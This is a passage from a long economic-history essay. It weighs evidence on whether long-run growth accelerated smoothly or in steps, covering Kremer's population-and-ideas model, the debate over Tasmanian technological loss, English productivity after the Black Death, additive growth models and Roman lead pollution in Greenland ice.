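| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 0.995 |
| 2000 | ±1% | close to 1 |

Some of the best evidence that growth was already accelerating long before industry depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. In the standard estimates, population grew faster between 1 and 1500 CE than in the ten thousand years before. But this acceleration disappears if the true population in 1 CE was one and a half times the estimate, which is well within HYDE's margin of error.

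Most of the reliable evidence therefore comes from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The three centuries before 1800 provide some, since population clearly grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%.

Separate regional histories would be a better test than one world series, but Roodman considered using them and abandoned the idea. Eurasia makes up most of the world total, so studying it alone changes little. For the Americas before Columbus, McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates in more than eleven thousand years.

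### Garfinkel's case against the smooth curve

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel published a long review of this evidence, summarised in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He found very little support for the idea that the growth rate had risen in line with the size of the economy since farming began. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought the earlier data were equally consistent with slow, irregular growth that gave way to fast growth in a single transition.

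Garfinkel first objects to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A regression on these guesses may show little more than how whoever made them thought populations grow.

Garfinkel also objects that the fit depends on the last few centuries. A regression that includes industrial growth will find that growth rose with population, because both are high at the end of the series. Theories of the Industrial Revolution all accept this but differ about the period before it. When Garfinkel ran the regression on population up to 1700, B was not significantly different from 0, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55, but it includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth. On these figures, the pre-industrial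 data can rule out a steep hyperbola but cannot distinguish a gentle one from steady exponential growth.

His third line of evidence comes from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count the dated remains from each period in a region and treat a larger number as a sign of more people. These studies often show one burst of rapid growth in a region sometime between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the archaeologists usually connect with the start of intensive farming there. If they are right, the farming revolution was a set of separate regional accelerations, and the world curve looks smooth partly because it adds them together.

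This would be evidence against a single smooth process, but it would not support Hanson's growth modes either. Garfinkel prefers a picture in which growth in each pre-industrial era was irregular and hard to describe, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

### The replies

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had spent much of his effort testing whether B equals 1 rather than whether it is above 0. Rejecting B = 1 shows that Kremer's estimate was too high, but any B above 0 still implies accelerating growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed that the second question was more important and that his document had mixed the two. The correction weakens some of his case, especially the radiocarbon part, where he had mostly compared the results with B = 1, but it doesn't affect his interval for the years before 1700.

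Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but he thinks that what we would believe without them favours a smooth curve. He argues that a model of three separate exponentials should fit better than a smooth curve even if it is false, because it has more adjustable parameters. He also thinks it is a very bad fit for the data since 1500, which Garfinkel trusts most. He suspects that people take the step model seriously largely because they grew up hearing about revolutions.

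Garfinkel was not persuaded by the radiocarbon evidence either. The bursts come at different times in different regions, and "the beginning of intensive agriculture" seemed to him to be placed wherever the line started to rise. He had also fitted curves to random histories from smooth models and found that two exponentials joined together often fit those well too. People may also leave more datable remains when they change how they live, even if their numbers stay the same. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

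Christiano argued that, for the regression, widely separated dates are more informative than growth rates from one interval to the next. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But he noted that this inference is sensitive to the population estimates. If population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the previous ten thousand years, which is believable, so growth need not have sped up.

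Garfinkel replied to the point about simplicity by arguing that a transition need not look like a sum of neat exponentials, particularly when new methods spread unevenly around the world. Potatoes and maize also arrived from the Americas after 1500, a one-off event that may have caused much of the population growth in Europe and China. And he found it hard to believe that one equation with a few constants could describe foragers, peasants and factory workers alike. Like the preference for fewer parameters, this last argument rests more on judgement than on data, as he admitted.

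Part of the disagreement is about whether the chance of an acceleration depends on calendar time or on how many times the economy has doubled. If it depends on calendar time, the thousands of years before 1500 without a clear acceleration are strong evidence against a smooth trend. Christiano supposes that it depends on doublings, and the economy doubled only a handful of times in those years, so they are rather weak evidence. By the same reasoning, the slowdown since the 1960s should count for more than its length in years suggests, and Christiano accepts that it raises the odds of stagnation.

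Roodman's view was closer to Garfinkel's than his equation might suggest. He called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of the review, found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past. But he thought the episodic view still lacked a theory, with equations in which the present state of the economy determines when the next episode begins.

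The choice between steps and a curve also matters less for forecasts than it might seem. Garfinkel thinks that someone who fully accepted the step model, and knew only that growth had jumped twice, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Christiano concludes from the smooth record that another acceleration may or may not come soon. World totals are unlikely to help much more in showing whether growth came in steps, because they combine countries that industrialised at different times. Records from a single country, such as those on productivity in England, are a better place to look for a step.

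## Why would larger societies grow faster?

The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop between population and ideas. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because any number of people can use one at the same time. A farmer who lends a neighbour a plough has to stop ploughing, but both of them can use the idea of a plough. Inventing the plough also takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million go on to use it. More people have more ideas because each person is a potential inventor, as the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960. And in a Malthusian economy, better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas.

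The last link has some direct support. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries whose land and technology differed for reasons outside their economies. Before 1500, countries with better land and technology had denser populations, but their people were not significantly richer.

### Kremer's two equations

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into mathematics. Let p be population and A the level of technology. The equation for technology is:

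growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is how much the average person contributes to research. It stays constant, so doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

The equation for population comes from farming a fixed amount of land. Output is A × p^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is output divided by p, which equals A / p^(1−α). In a Malthusian economy income always returns to the same level, so p^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A. This gives:

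growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Kremer puts 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, at no more than about a third. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports at least 3% more people. Substituting the first equation into the second gives his result:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Since g and α are constants, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, the value von Foerster had found by fitting a curve.

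The first equation assumes that a 1% improvement is as easy to make in an advanced society as in a primitive one. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version:

growth rate of A = g × p / A^(1−φ)

If φ is 1, this is Kremer's equation. If φ is less than 1, each further 1% improvement takes more work than the last, and B becomes 1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0 and land's share is a third, B is two thirds. Population growth still accelerates, because each improvement adds enough people to make up for the extra work. With land's share at a third, φ would have to fall to −2 before the acceleration stopped.

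A rival explanation is that existing technology speeds up further progress, regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculates that φ would then have to be about 4 to match the population record. But technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ at 4 this would have made it grow eight times as fast, when in fact growth sped up nowhere near that much. φ may have been high in the past and fallen since, but Kremer finds this less plausible than an effect of population.

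In this theory, growth depends on how many people can learn from one another, so populous countries need not grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used inventions from all over the world. A fair test therefore has to compare societies that had no contact with one another.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most people and should have advanced fastest. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact with the Americas.

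| Region | Area (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | Farming, cities, iron, ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | Foraging, without those tools |
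| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after isolation |

The regions rank in exactly the same order by technology as by area. Kremer calculates that if area made no difference, this order would occur one time in 24 for the four inhabited regions and one time in 120 for all five.

These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a large area has other advantages besides more inventors. It usually has more species worth domesticating. The Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while the Americas had maize and potatoes but few large animals that could be domesticated, and Australia had almost nothing to farm or herd. Climate differed too, and more than half of Australia is desert. The geographer Jared Diamond, whose article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* was Kremer's source on Tasmania, later argued that Eurasia's size and common climate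 made it easy to share crops, animals and techniques. All these explanations predict much the same ranking as Kremer's. With only five cases, nobody can separate the effect of population from the effects of species and climate.

The density ranking at the bottom of the table is also uncertain. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) reports estimates of the island's population from 800 to 20,000, and favours the higher ones. With 9,000 people, one of the estimates it discusses, Tasmania would have been five times as densely populated as Kremer's Australia.

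Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the value of g that gives the Old World its actual density in 1500. The model's predictions of 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania are reasonable. But it predicts only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. The value of g is also far too high, because it implies that the Old World's population was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in about 1573. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer gets a closer prediction for the Americas, about 0.2, by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

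The same ranking could mean that small regions stop growing once they reach a limit. Widdowson (2020), in *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, suggests that the size of an isolated territory limits its population and technology, and points out that both had been steady in Australia for thousands of years. Kremer's model also predicts near-stagnation there, with density rising by only a tenth in 11,500 years. But Williams (2018) estimates that fewer than 30,000 people lived in Australia while the seas were rising. If that is right, the population had grown more than sixfold by 1500, and the regions did not start at the same density. The comparison is therefore good evidence that larger isolated regions developed further, but weak evidence for Kremer's equation.

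### Did Tasmania lose techniques because it was small?

In Kremer's simple model, a small society can advance slowly but cannot lose technology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that Tasmania did lose technology. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, and fish bones vanished from the island's archaeological record at about the same time. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians also had no nets, spear-throwers or fitted cold-weather clothing, though they may never have had some of these.

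Henrich's explanation is imperfect copying. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and a large group is more likely to include one of those few. The average change in skill per generation is:

change in skill = spread × (0.577 + ln N) − loss

Whether a group of N people who learn from one another can maintain a skill depends on the loss, which is how far a typical copy falls short, and the spread, which is how much copies vary. If the loss is five times the spread, the group needs about 83 people to maintain the skill. If the loss is eight times the spread, it needs about 1,670. A shrinking group can therefore keep its simple skills while losing the difficult ones.

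Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that the Tasmanians did not lose their difficult skills. Bone points are the only kind of artefact they definitely stopped making, and these required little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, so their population was surely large enough to preserve the skill of making bone points. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, although Henrich asks why seal bones then continue in the record after fish bones stop.

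The two sides also disagree about how poor the Tasmanian toolkit was. Henrich counted about 24 items and credited mainland Australians with hundreds more. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, count 11 Tasmanian tools for getting food, compared with 10, 15 and 16 in three other Aboriginal groups. This corrects a large exaggeration, but two of those three groups also live on islands. The third, the Arrernte of central Australia, had tools with 42 parts in total, compared with 14 for the Tasmanians.

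Vaesen and colleagues also object to how people learn in the model. If children learn only from a parent, or copy whatever most people do, a larger population no longer brings more skill. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer that these are extreme cases. If learners copy the most skilled person even occasionally, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The mathematics seems right, and people do often imitate experts.

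Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex technology. The two on farmers or herders supported population size, and the six on hunter-gatherers did not. Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure where neighbouring groups exchange ideas. Islands avoid much of this problem, and one of the two favourable studies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found simpler fishing tools on islands with fewer people. But larger societies also have more specialists, which could explain the result even if they have no advantage in copying.

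Experiments are also inconclusive. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups developed more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, participants made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. Flight distance improved over successive generations of participants when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four.

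In their *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen and colleagues say they reject using population size to explain the archaeological record, but do not rule out that it has an effect. They have the better case on Tasmania, because the only certain loss there was of an easy technique. Even if Henrich is right, his model gives limited support to Kremer's. In Henrich's equation, growing from 10,000 learners to 100,000 helps no more than growing from 1,000 to 10,000, whereas in Kremer's it helps ten times as much.

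### Why the loop weakened

The loop depends on extra output turning into extra people, and Kremer's fuller model explains why this stopped. Parents can raise only so many children, so population growth has a maximum, while technology keeps improving faster as the population grows. If population can grow by at most 3% a year and land's share of output is a third, population growth can keep income per person from rising only while technology improves by 1% a year or less. Any faster progress makes people richer.

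Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. When wages are higher, parents give up more pay for time spent on childcare, and they spend more on educating each child. This fall in fertility is part of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. In Kremer's data, world population growth reached 1.8% a year in the 1950s, peaked at 2.0% in the 1960s and fell back to 1.8% in the 1980s. His statistical tests showed little evidence of a break, but he expected growth to keep falling because incomes were rising. By 2020 it was about 1%.

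In 2000, the economists Oded Galor and David Weil gave education a larger role in explaining growth. Their unified growth theory covers the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition in a single model. At first technology changes slowly, so schooling brings little benefit and families use extra output to raise more children. The growing population gradually speeds up technological change. Education then becomes more valuable, because educated people cope better with new methods, and parents choose to have fewer children and school them for longer. Educated workers improve technology faster still, and lower fertility stops population growth from using up the gains, so income per person can keep rising.

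The theory shows how a gradual build-up could produce what looks like a sudden revolution once families start to behave differently. But it was designed to explain a transition that was already known, and other models can do the same. The model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) produces thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries.

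### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Once population no longer responds to output, Jones's equation gives a very different result. For technology to grow at a steady rate, A^(1−φ) has to grow as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grows at rate n, then:

growth rate of A = n / (1 − φ)

For example, if φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. Economists call this model semi-endogenous, because research drives growth but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model.

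There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Falling returns like these are compatible with hyperbolic growth in the past, when each improvement also increased the population. Kremer shows that one version of the equation can fit both the Malthusian and modern periods. With φ at 0.4 and total research rising slightly faster than population, B is 1 in the Malthusian era, and modern technology improves by 2% a year when population grows by 1%. He chose the two constants to match those two facts, so the fit shows that the periods are consistent but does not test the theory.

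The United States is a puzzle for Jones's model. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. A rising share of workers in research could explain this, but that share cannot rise forever. Roodman adds that even if ideas get harder to find, growth could accelerate again if every input to production grows with output. Population no longer grows with output, so something else, perhaps AI, would have to take people's place.

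### What the theory predicts for any civilisation

Growth should accelerate wherever more minds produce more ideas, ideas spread easily, and extra output supports more minds, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. This acceleration need not come in steps. Kremer suggests that a group of related inventions could produce a burst of growth, which is one possible explanation of the Industrial Revolution, but his equations do not predict when such bursts occur.

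Several of the assumptions come from human biology and behaviour. Human children take many years to raise and teach, which limits how fast the number of inventors can grow. People also have fewer children when they become rich. A species whose numbers kept rising with its output could stay in the feedback loop until it ran short of land or energy. A species whose members kept their discoveries secret might never enter the loop.

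The theory also treats g as roughly constant over long periods, although Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions change how much people invent. Their effect can be large. In 1750 China had about 225 million people and Europe 140 million, but the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. Kremer expects the effects of institutions to average out over thousands of years. In any one civilisation, however, they could determine whether an industrial revolution happens early, late or not at all.

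## How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

The change from farming to industry is the only one of Hanson's transitions that left detailed records, and some of the best are British. Historians once thought that British growth accelerated abruptly after about 1760. T. S. Ashton wrote in 1948 that a "wave of gadgets" swept over England, and the economist Walt Rostow later dated the whole "take-off" to the two decades after 1783.

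In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley concluded that British growth during the Industrial Revolution had been much slower than earlier estimates suggested. Those estimates had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which expanded very quickly but were a small part of the economy. If output grew more slowly and still reached the same level in the nineteenth century, it must have started from a higher one. So Britain was already fairly rich by 1750, and much of its growth must have come before then. On Crafts and Harley's figures, income per person grew by an average of only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate at which it doubles in about 145 years.

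Growth in total output sped up over several generations. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) reproduces Crafts's later estimates, in which British output grew by 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780 and by 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873. Total factor productivity growth rose only from 0.05% to 0.35% a year, which accounts for one-sixth of the increase in output growth. The rest came from more workers, capital and education.

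### Separating productivity from plague

Crafts's TFP estimates start in 1760 because there are no reliable figures for capital before then. English wage records go back to the thirteenth century, but wages are a poor guide to productivity. They rose after the Black Death of 1348 because there were fewer workers for the same land, which would have raised wages even without better farming methods.

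Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two effects for England between 1250 and 1870. In their simplest version, workers produce output from a fixed amount of land, and employers pay a wage equal to what one more worker would add. This gives:

log of wage = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

Here α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. To estimate it, Bouscasse and colleagues compare wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all of the change. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. They get an α of 0.7, which means that a 1% larger population lowers wages by about 0.7%.

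Any change in wages not due to population then counts as a change in productivity. For example, if the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%, because 2^0.7 is about 1.62. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by about 1630 both were almost exactly the same as in 1300. Productivity had therefore hardly changed in three centuries. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population rose together, which requires productivity growth.

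The fuller versions add capital, occasional plagues and the effect of wages on population growth. The table shows average productivity growth per decade.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and land only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, land's role fixed | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, land's role falling after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which most of the jump after 1810 disappears. Food, fodder and firewood all need land, so land limits the energy available to an economy that runs on people, animals and wood. Coal removed this limit. In 1560 it supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales. By 1850 it supplied 92%, and total energy use was 28 times as large.

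Rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew very rapidly, which is evidence that land came to matter less. By the model's estimate, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29% in 1860. England's population grew very fast after 1760, and if land had still mattered as much, wages should have fallen sharply. They rose, and a model that keeps land's role fixed can explain this only with productivity growth of 16% a decade. If land's role is allowed to shrink, population growth lowers wages less, and productivity growth of 5% a decade is enough.

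Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether the shift away from land counts as a rise in productivity depends on how detailed a model one wants. The estimated acceleration depends on the same choice. Productivity growth became about two and a half times faster in their preferred version of the model, and more than five times faster when land's role is held fixed.

### Does England show a step?

These estimates cannot prove that growth came in steps, because the model assumes that it did. In the model, average productivity growth can take only three values, and Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the last change at 1810 in advance. Of the two dates, they estimated only the earlier one from the data. The most likely date is 1600, but the simplest version of the model gives a probability of more than a quarter that the change came after 1680.

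Still, two centuries of slow but real productivity growth do not match a quick jump from farming to industry. That growth may also help explain why Hanson's four-mode fit needed an extra mode between farming and industry.

Other methods give conflicting results for the period before 1600. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) use estimates of national output and find strong productivity growth in Britain after the Black Death. Their figures show Britain staying richer as its population recovered, whereas the wage series falls back. The economist Gregory Clark combined wages with land rents and returns on capital, and his series shows England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark found the swings in this series inexplicable unless they were measurement error. The claim of zero growth before 1600 is therefore much less secure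 than the claim that growth was under way well before 1760.

The population estimates also imply that income gains in a Malthusian economy could last longer than usually assumed. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so England needed more than a century to make up half of the people lost in a plague. With land as important as it was before industry, productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double wages, and 6% would quadruple them. Once productivity growth stopped, wages would take centuries to fall back, so an efflorescence is possible without any escape from the Malthusian system. With land as important as it was in 1860, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages 19-fold.

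### Fewer and smaller setbacks

Growth over a century also depends on how often an economy shrinks. Broadberry and Wallis split average growth in income per person into the contributions of years when income rose and years when it fell. Their figures for Britain show that the improvement after 1750 did not come from faster growth in good years.

| British income per person | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 |
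|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 52% | 54% |
| Average change in those years | +2.85% | +2.47% |
| Average change in the other years | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| Average over all years | +0.15% | +0.43% |

The same is true of longer periods and other countries. Between 1348 and 1870, Britain and the Netherlands had fewer runs of three or more bad years than Italy and Spain, while Italy had more runs of good years than Britain or the Netherlands. Across 18 countries in Europe and the New World, average growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55% in 1950–2008. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79% of that increase to economies shrinking less.

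They argue that faster technological progress cannot be the main explanation, because it should also have raised growth in good years. But the British figures in the table roughly fit a combination of smaller swings in both directions and a general improvement of 0.28 points a year. The smaller swings would have reduced gains and losses about equally, leaving the average the same. Technology could have supplied the improvement if something else, such as political stability, made the economy steadier. Errors in the early annual estimates may also exaggerate the swings.

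The Dutch record is better evidence that fast progress was not enough for sustained growth. Productivity in Holland grew by 0.64% a year between 1540 and 1620, faster than Crafts's estimates for Britain during the Industrial Revolution. It then fell sharply until 1665, and its growth showed no upward trend from 1540 to 1800 overall. Britain's growth after 1760 was unusual mainly because it was not reversed.

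### Two centuries of steady growth

Roodman found that American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. The blog Nintil, using Angus Maddison's data, gives similar averages of 1.76% since 1800 and 1.95% since 1870. Nintil's averages imply growth of about 1.4% a year before 1870, so growth did accelerate somewhat early on. But if the Industrial Revolution had begun a continuing acceleration, growth in the richest countries should have kept rising. At 1.7% a year, income rises about 29-fold in two centuries, and an economy that has grown that much should be growing far faster if its growth rate rises with its size.

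There is no sign of another step on the scale of Hanson's either. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during these two centuries, and none moved the economy to a permanently higher growth rate. Growth in total American output has slowed because population growth has fallen. If output per person grew 1.7% a year throughout, total growth would have dropped from about 4.6% a year in the 1820s to 2.4% in the 2010s. However, the United States spent much of the nineteenth century catching up with Britain, so its early growth came partly from imitation.

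### Growth by constant amounts

The percentage growth rate of productivity may even fall over time. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, which is a smaller percentage as its level rises. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after sixty.

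Philippon fitted an additive and an exponential model to American data for 1947–1983. The additive model predicted the next 36 years well, but the exponential model predicted far too much growth. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

A single straight line doesn't fit the longer record, so Philippon allows the yearly gain to change occasionally. He finds that it rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and connects the last two increases with the technologies of the second industrial revolution, particularly electricity. The table sets productivity in 1930 at 1 and gives growth rates calculated from his figures.

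| Period | Yearly gain | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

This step model differs from Hanson's, in which the economy settles at a new percentage growth rate after each jump. Here the rate gradually falls after each jump. A jump around 1930 followed by a slow decline could still produce a steady average over a century, so the additive model is compatible with the American record. If no further jump comes, percentage growth eventually approaches zero, although living standards keep rising.

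The ninefold jump in 1930 is partly an artefact of a change in data. Philippon uses British income per person, raised to the power of two-thirds, as a stand-in for productivity until 1930, and American TFP after that. The American data alone show a smaller break in the 1930s. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, estimate that the yearly gain rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 0.02 to 0.07, with TFP in 1890 set at 1.

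The essay *Report likelihood ratios* criticises the statistical comparison in Philippon's original 2022 version and calculates how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. For American TFP since 1954, this factor was at first about 50 in favour of the additive model. Most of that advantage arose because percentage swings in productivity have become smaller, which happens automatically if swings of constant absolute size surround a rising level. When both models allowed for shrinking swings, the factor fell to 1.56, which is very weak evidence.

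For British data going back to the thirteenth century, an exponential model did better than an additive model with the same number of breaks by a factor of 3,742. The author warns against trusting the exact number, since the fitting program may have missed the best solution. But the comparison shows that much of the additive model's success on the long record may come from its breaks. Similarly, a commenter on *Is growth linear not exponential* simulated 133 years of exponential growth and found that a line with one bend consistently fitted the results better than the exponential model that had generated them.

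Callum Jones (not the Charles Jones of the earlier growth model) and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They give both models equal numbers of breaks and let the size of the swings change. Even when they start with only a 10% weight on the additive model, American data from 1890 to 2022 raise that weight to nearly 100%. They add that they could not reject every model with milder acceleration, and a later version of their paper uses the more cautious phrase "conditionally additive". Their tests start in 1890 for the United States and 1950 for most other countries, so they provide no support for the breaks of 1650 and 1830.

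The additive model describes American productivity since the 1930s well, but it does not yet explain when breaks occur or how large they are. Philippon suggests that the probability of a break in any given year might be 0.5% to 1%. *Is growth linear not exponential* objects that breaks would then not become more frequent, although growth has accelerated over the very long run.

### The measure and the time scale

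The Industrial Revolution looks most dramatic in total output, which reflects growth in population and machinery as well as better methods. British output growth quadrupled within a century, but most estimates show a much smaller rise in productivity growth. The change also looks later in world output, whose growth peaked only after the Second World War, whereas British growth had already reached 2.4% a year by the mid-nineteenth century.

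How sudden the transition looks depends just as much on the time scale. It took 270 years, from 1600 to 1870, which is less than a third of the time output took to double under farming in Hanson's model, so it looks like a sudden step on a chart of ten thousand years. But the step model requires short transitions, and this one lasted at least as long as the industrial era has so far.

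## Why did Roman growth not lead to an industrial revolution?

English productivity rose slowly for a century and a half before the factories, so a long period of modest growth can lead to an industrial revolution. The Roman Empire at its height had a common currency, fairly safe seas and a capital of about a million people, but its growth later stopped and reversed without leading to one. The implications for other civilisations depend on how much Rome had grown and why its growth stopped.

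### How much did Rome grow?

In *Gibbon Was Right*, Jongman (2007) counts growth as real only if population and income per person rise together for a long time, because an empire can produce more simply by having more people. He argues that both rose in the last century or two BCE and the first century or two CE. Divers have found far more Mediterranean shipwrecks from this period than from the centuries before or after. Deposits of animal bones increased faster than population alone could explain, so people were probably eating more meat. Thigh bones also became longer, and by Jongman's figures Romans of the first and early second centuries were as tall as Europeans of the early twentieth.

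Each of these series has weaknesses. *Economic dynamics of the Early Roman Empire* (Oddo, Traverso and Verboven, 2026) points out that divers usually find a wreck by its heap of clay jars, but merchants began switching to wooden barrels in the second century. Part of the later fall in the number of known wrecks may therefore reflect the change in packaging. Jongman replies that many independent datasets follow the same pattern. Their agreement is good evidence that living standards rose, but it does not show by how much.

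The historian Keith Hopkins thought that much of Rome's visible wealth came from savings on armies rather than from growth. The imperial army of the first century had about 300,000 soldiers, while Ptolemaic Egypt, only one of the states Rome absorbed, may have had 240,000. In a passage that Heller reproduces in *Keith Hopkins, Economic Growth of the Roman Empire*, Hopkins argues that taxes which had once paid for the absorbed states' armies accumulated in Rome and other cities. This makes grand buildings poor evidence of growth, though it does not easily explain why people grew taller.

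In *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, Devereaux (2022) mentions estimates that production rose by around 25%, but calls them very speculative. Even if the whole increase came within two centuries, growth would have averaged only about 0.1% a year. British income per person grew more than four times as fast between 1700 and 1870.

### Lead in the Greenland ice

The most detailed record of Roman economic activity comes from Greenland. Roman smelters heated lead ore to as much as 1,200°C, and roughly 5% of the lead escaped into the air as fine particles. In about a week, winds carried some of it to the Arctic, where it fell with the snow. Each year's snow buried the previous year's and was compressed into ice, leaving a layered record of European smelting.

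*Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports about twelve measurements for each Roman year, taken by slowly melting 423 metres of ice core. Earlier researchers had only 18 samples for 1,900 years. McConnell and colleagues counted annual layers to date the ice to within a year or two, then subtracted the lead that came from dust and volcanoes. They used a model of winds and snowfall to estimate European emissions from the remainder, though the overall level is uncertain by a factor of two.

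Emissions were very low during the wars of the late Republic, in the first century BCE. They were nearly four times higher in the first two centuries of the Empire. They then plunged during the Antonine plague, which began in 165 CE, and stayed low for more than 500 years. McConnell and colleagues take this as evidence of substantial growth under the emperors.

The Roman economy cannot have quadrupled in anything like a century, because output would have had to grow by 1.4% a year, more than twice as fast as British output between 1760 and 1780. Part of the rise was a recovery from civil war. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (*Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline*, 2025) found an earlier peak in lead pollution, in the late second century BCE, in three Arctic ice cores. The American Geophysical Union (2019) also reported two Roman peaks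 in ice from Mont Blanc, one in the second century BCE and one in the second century CE.

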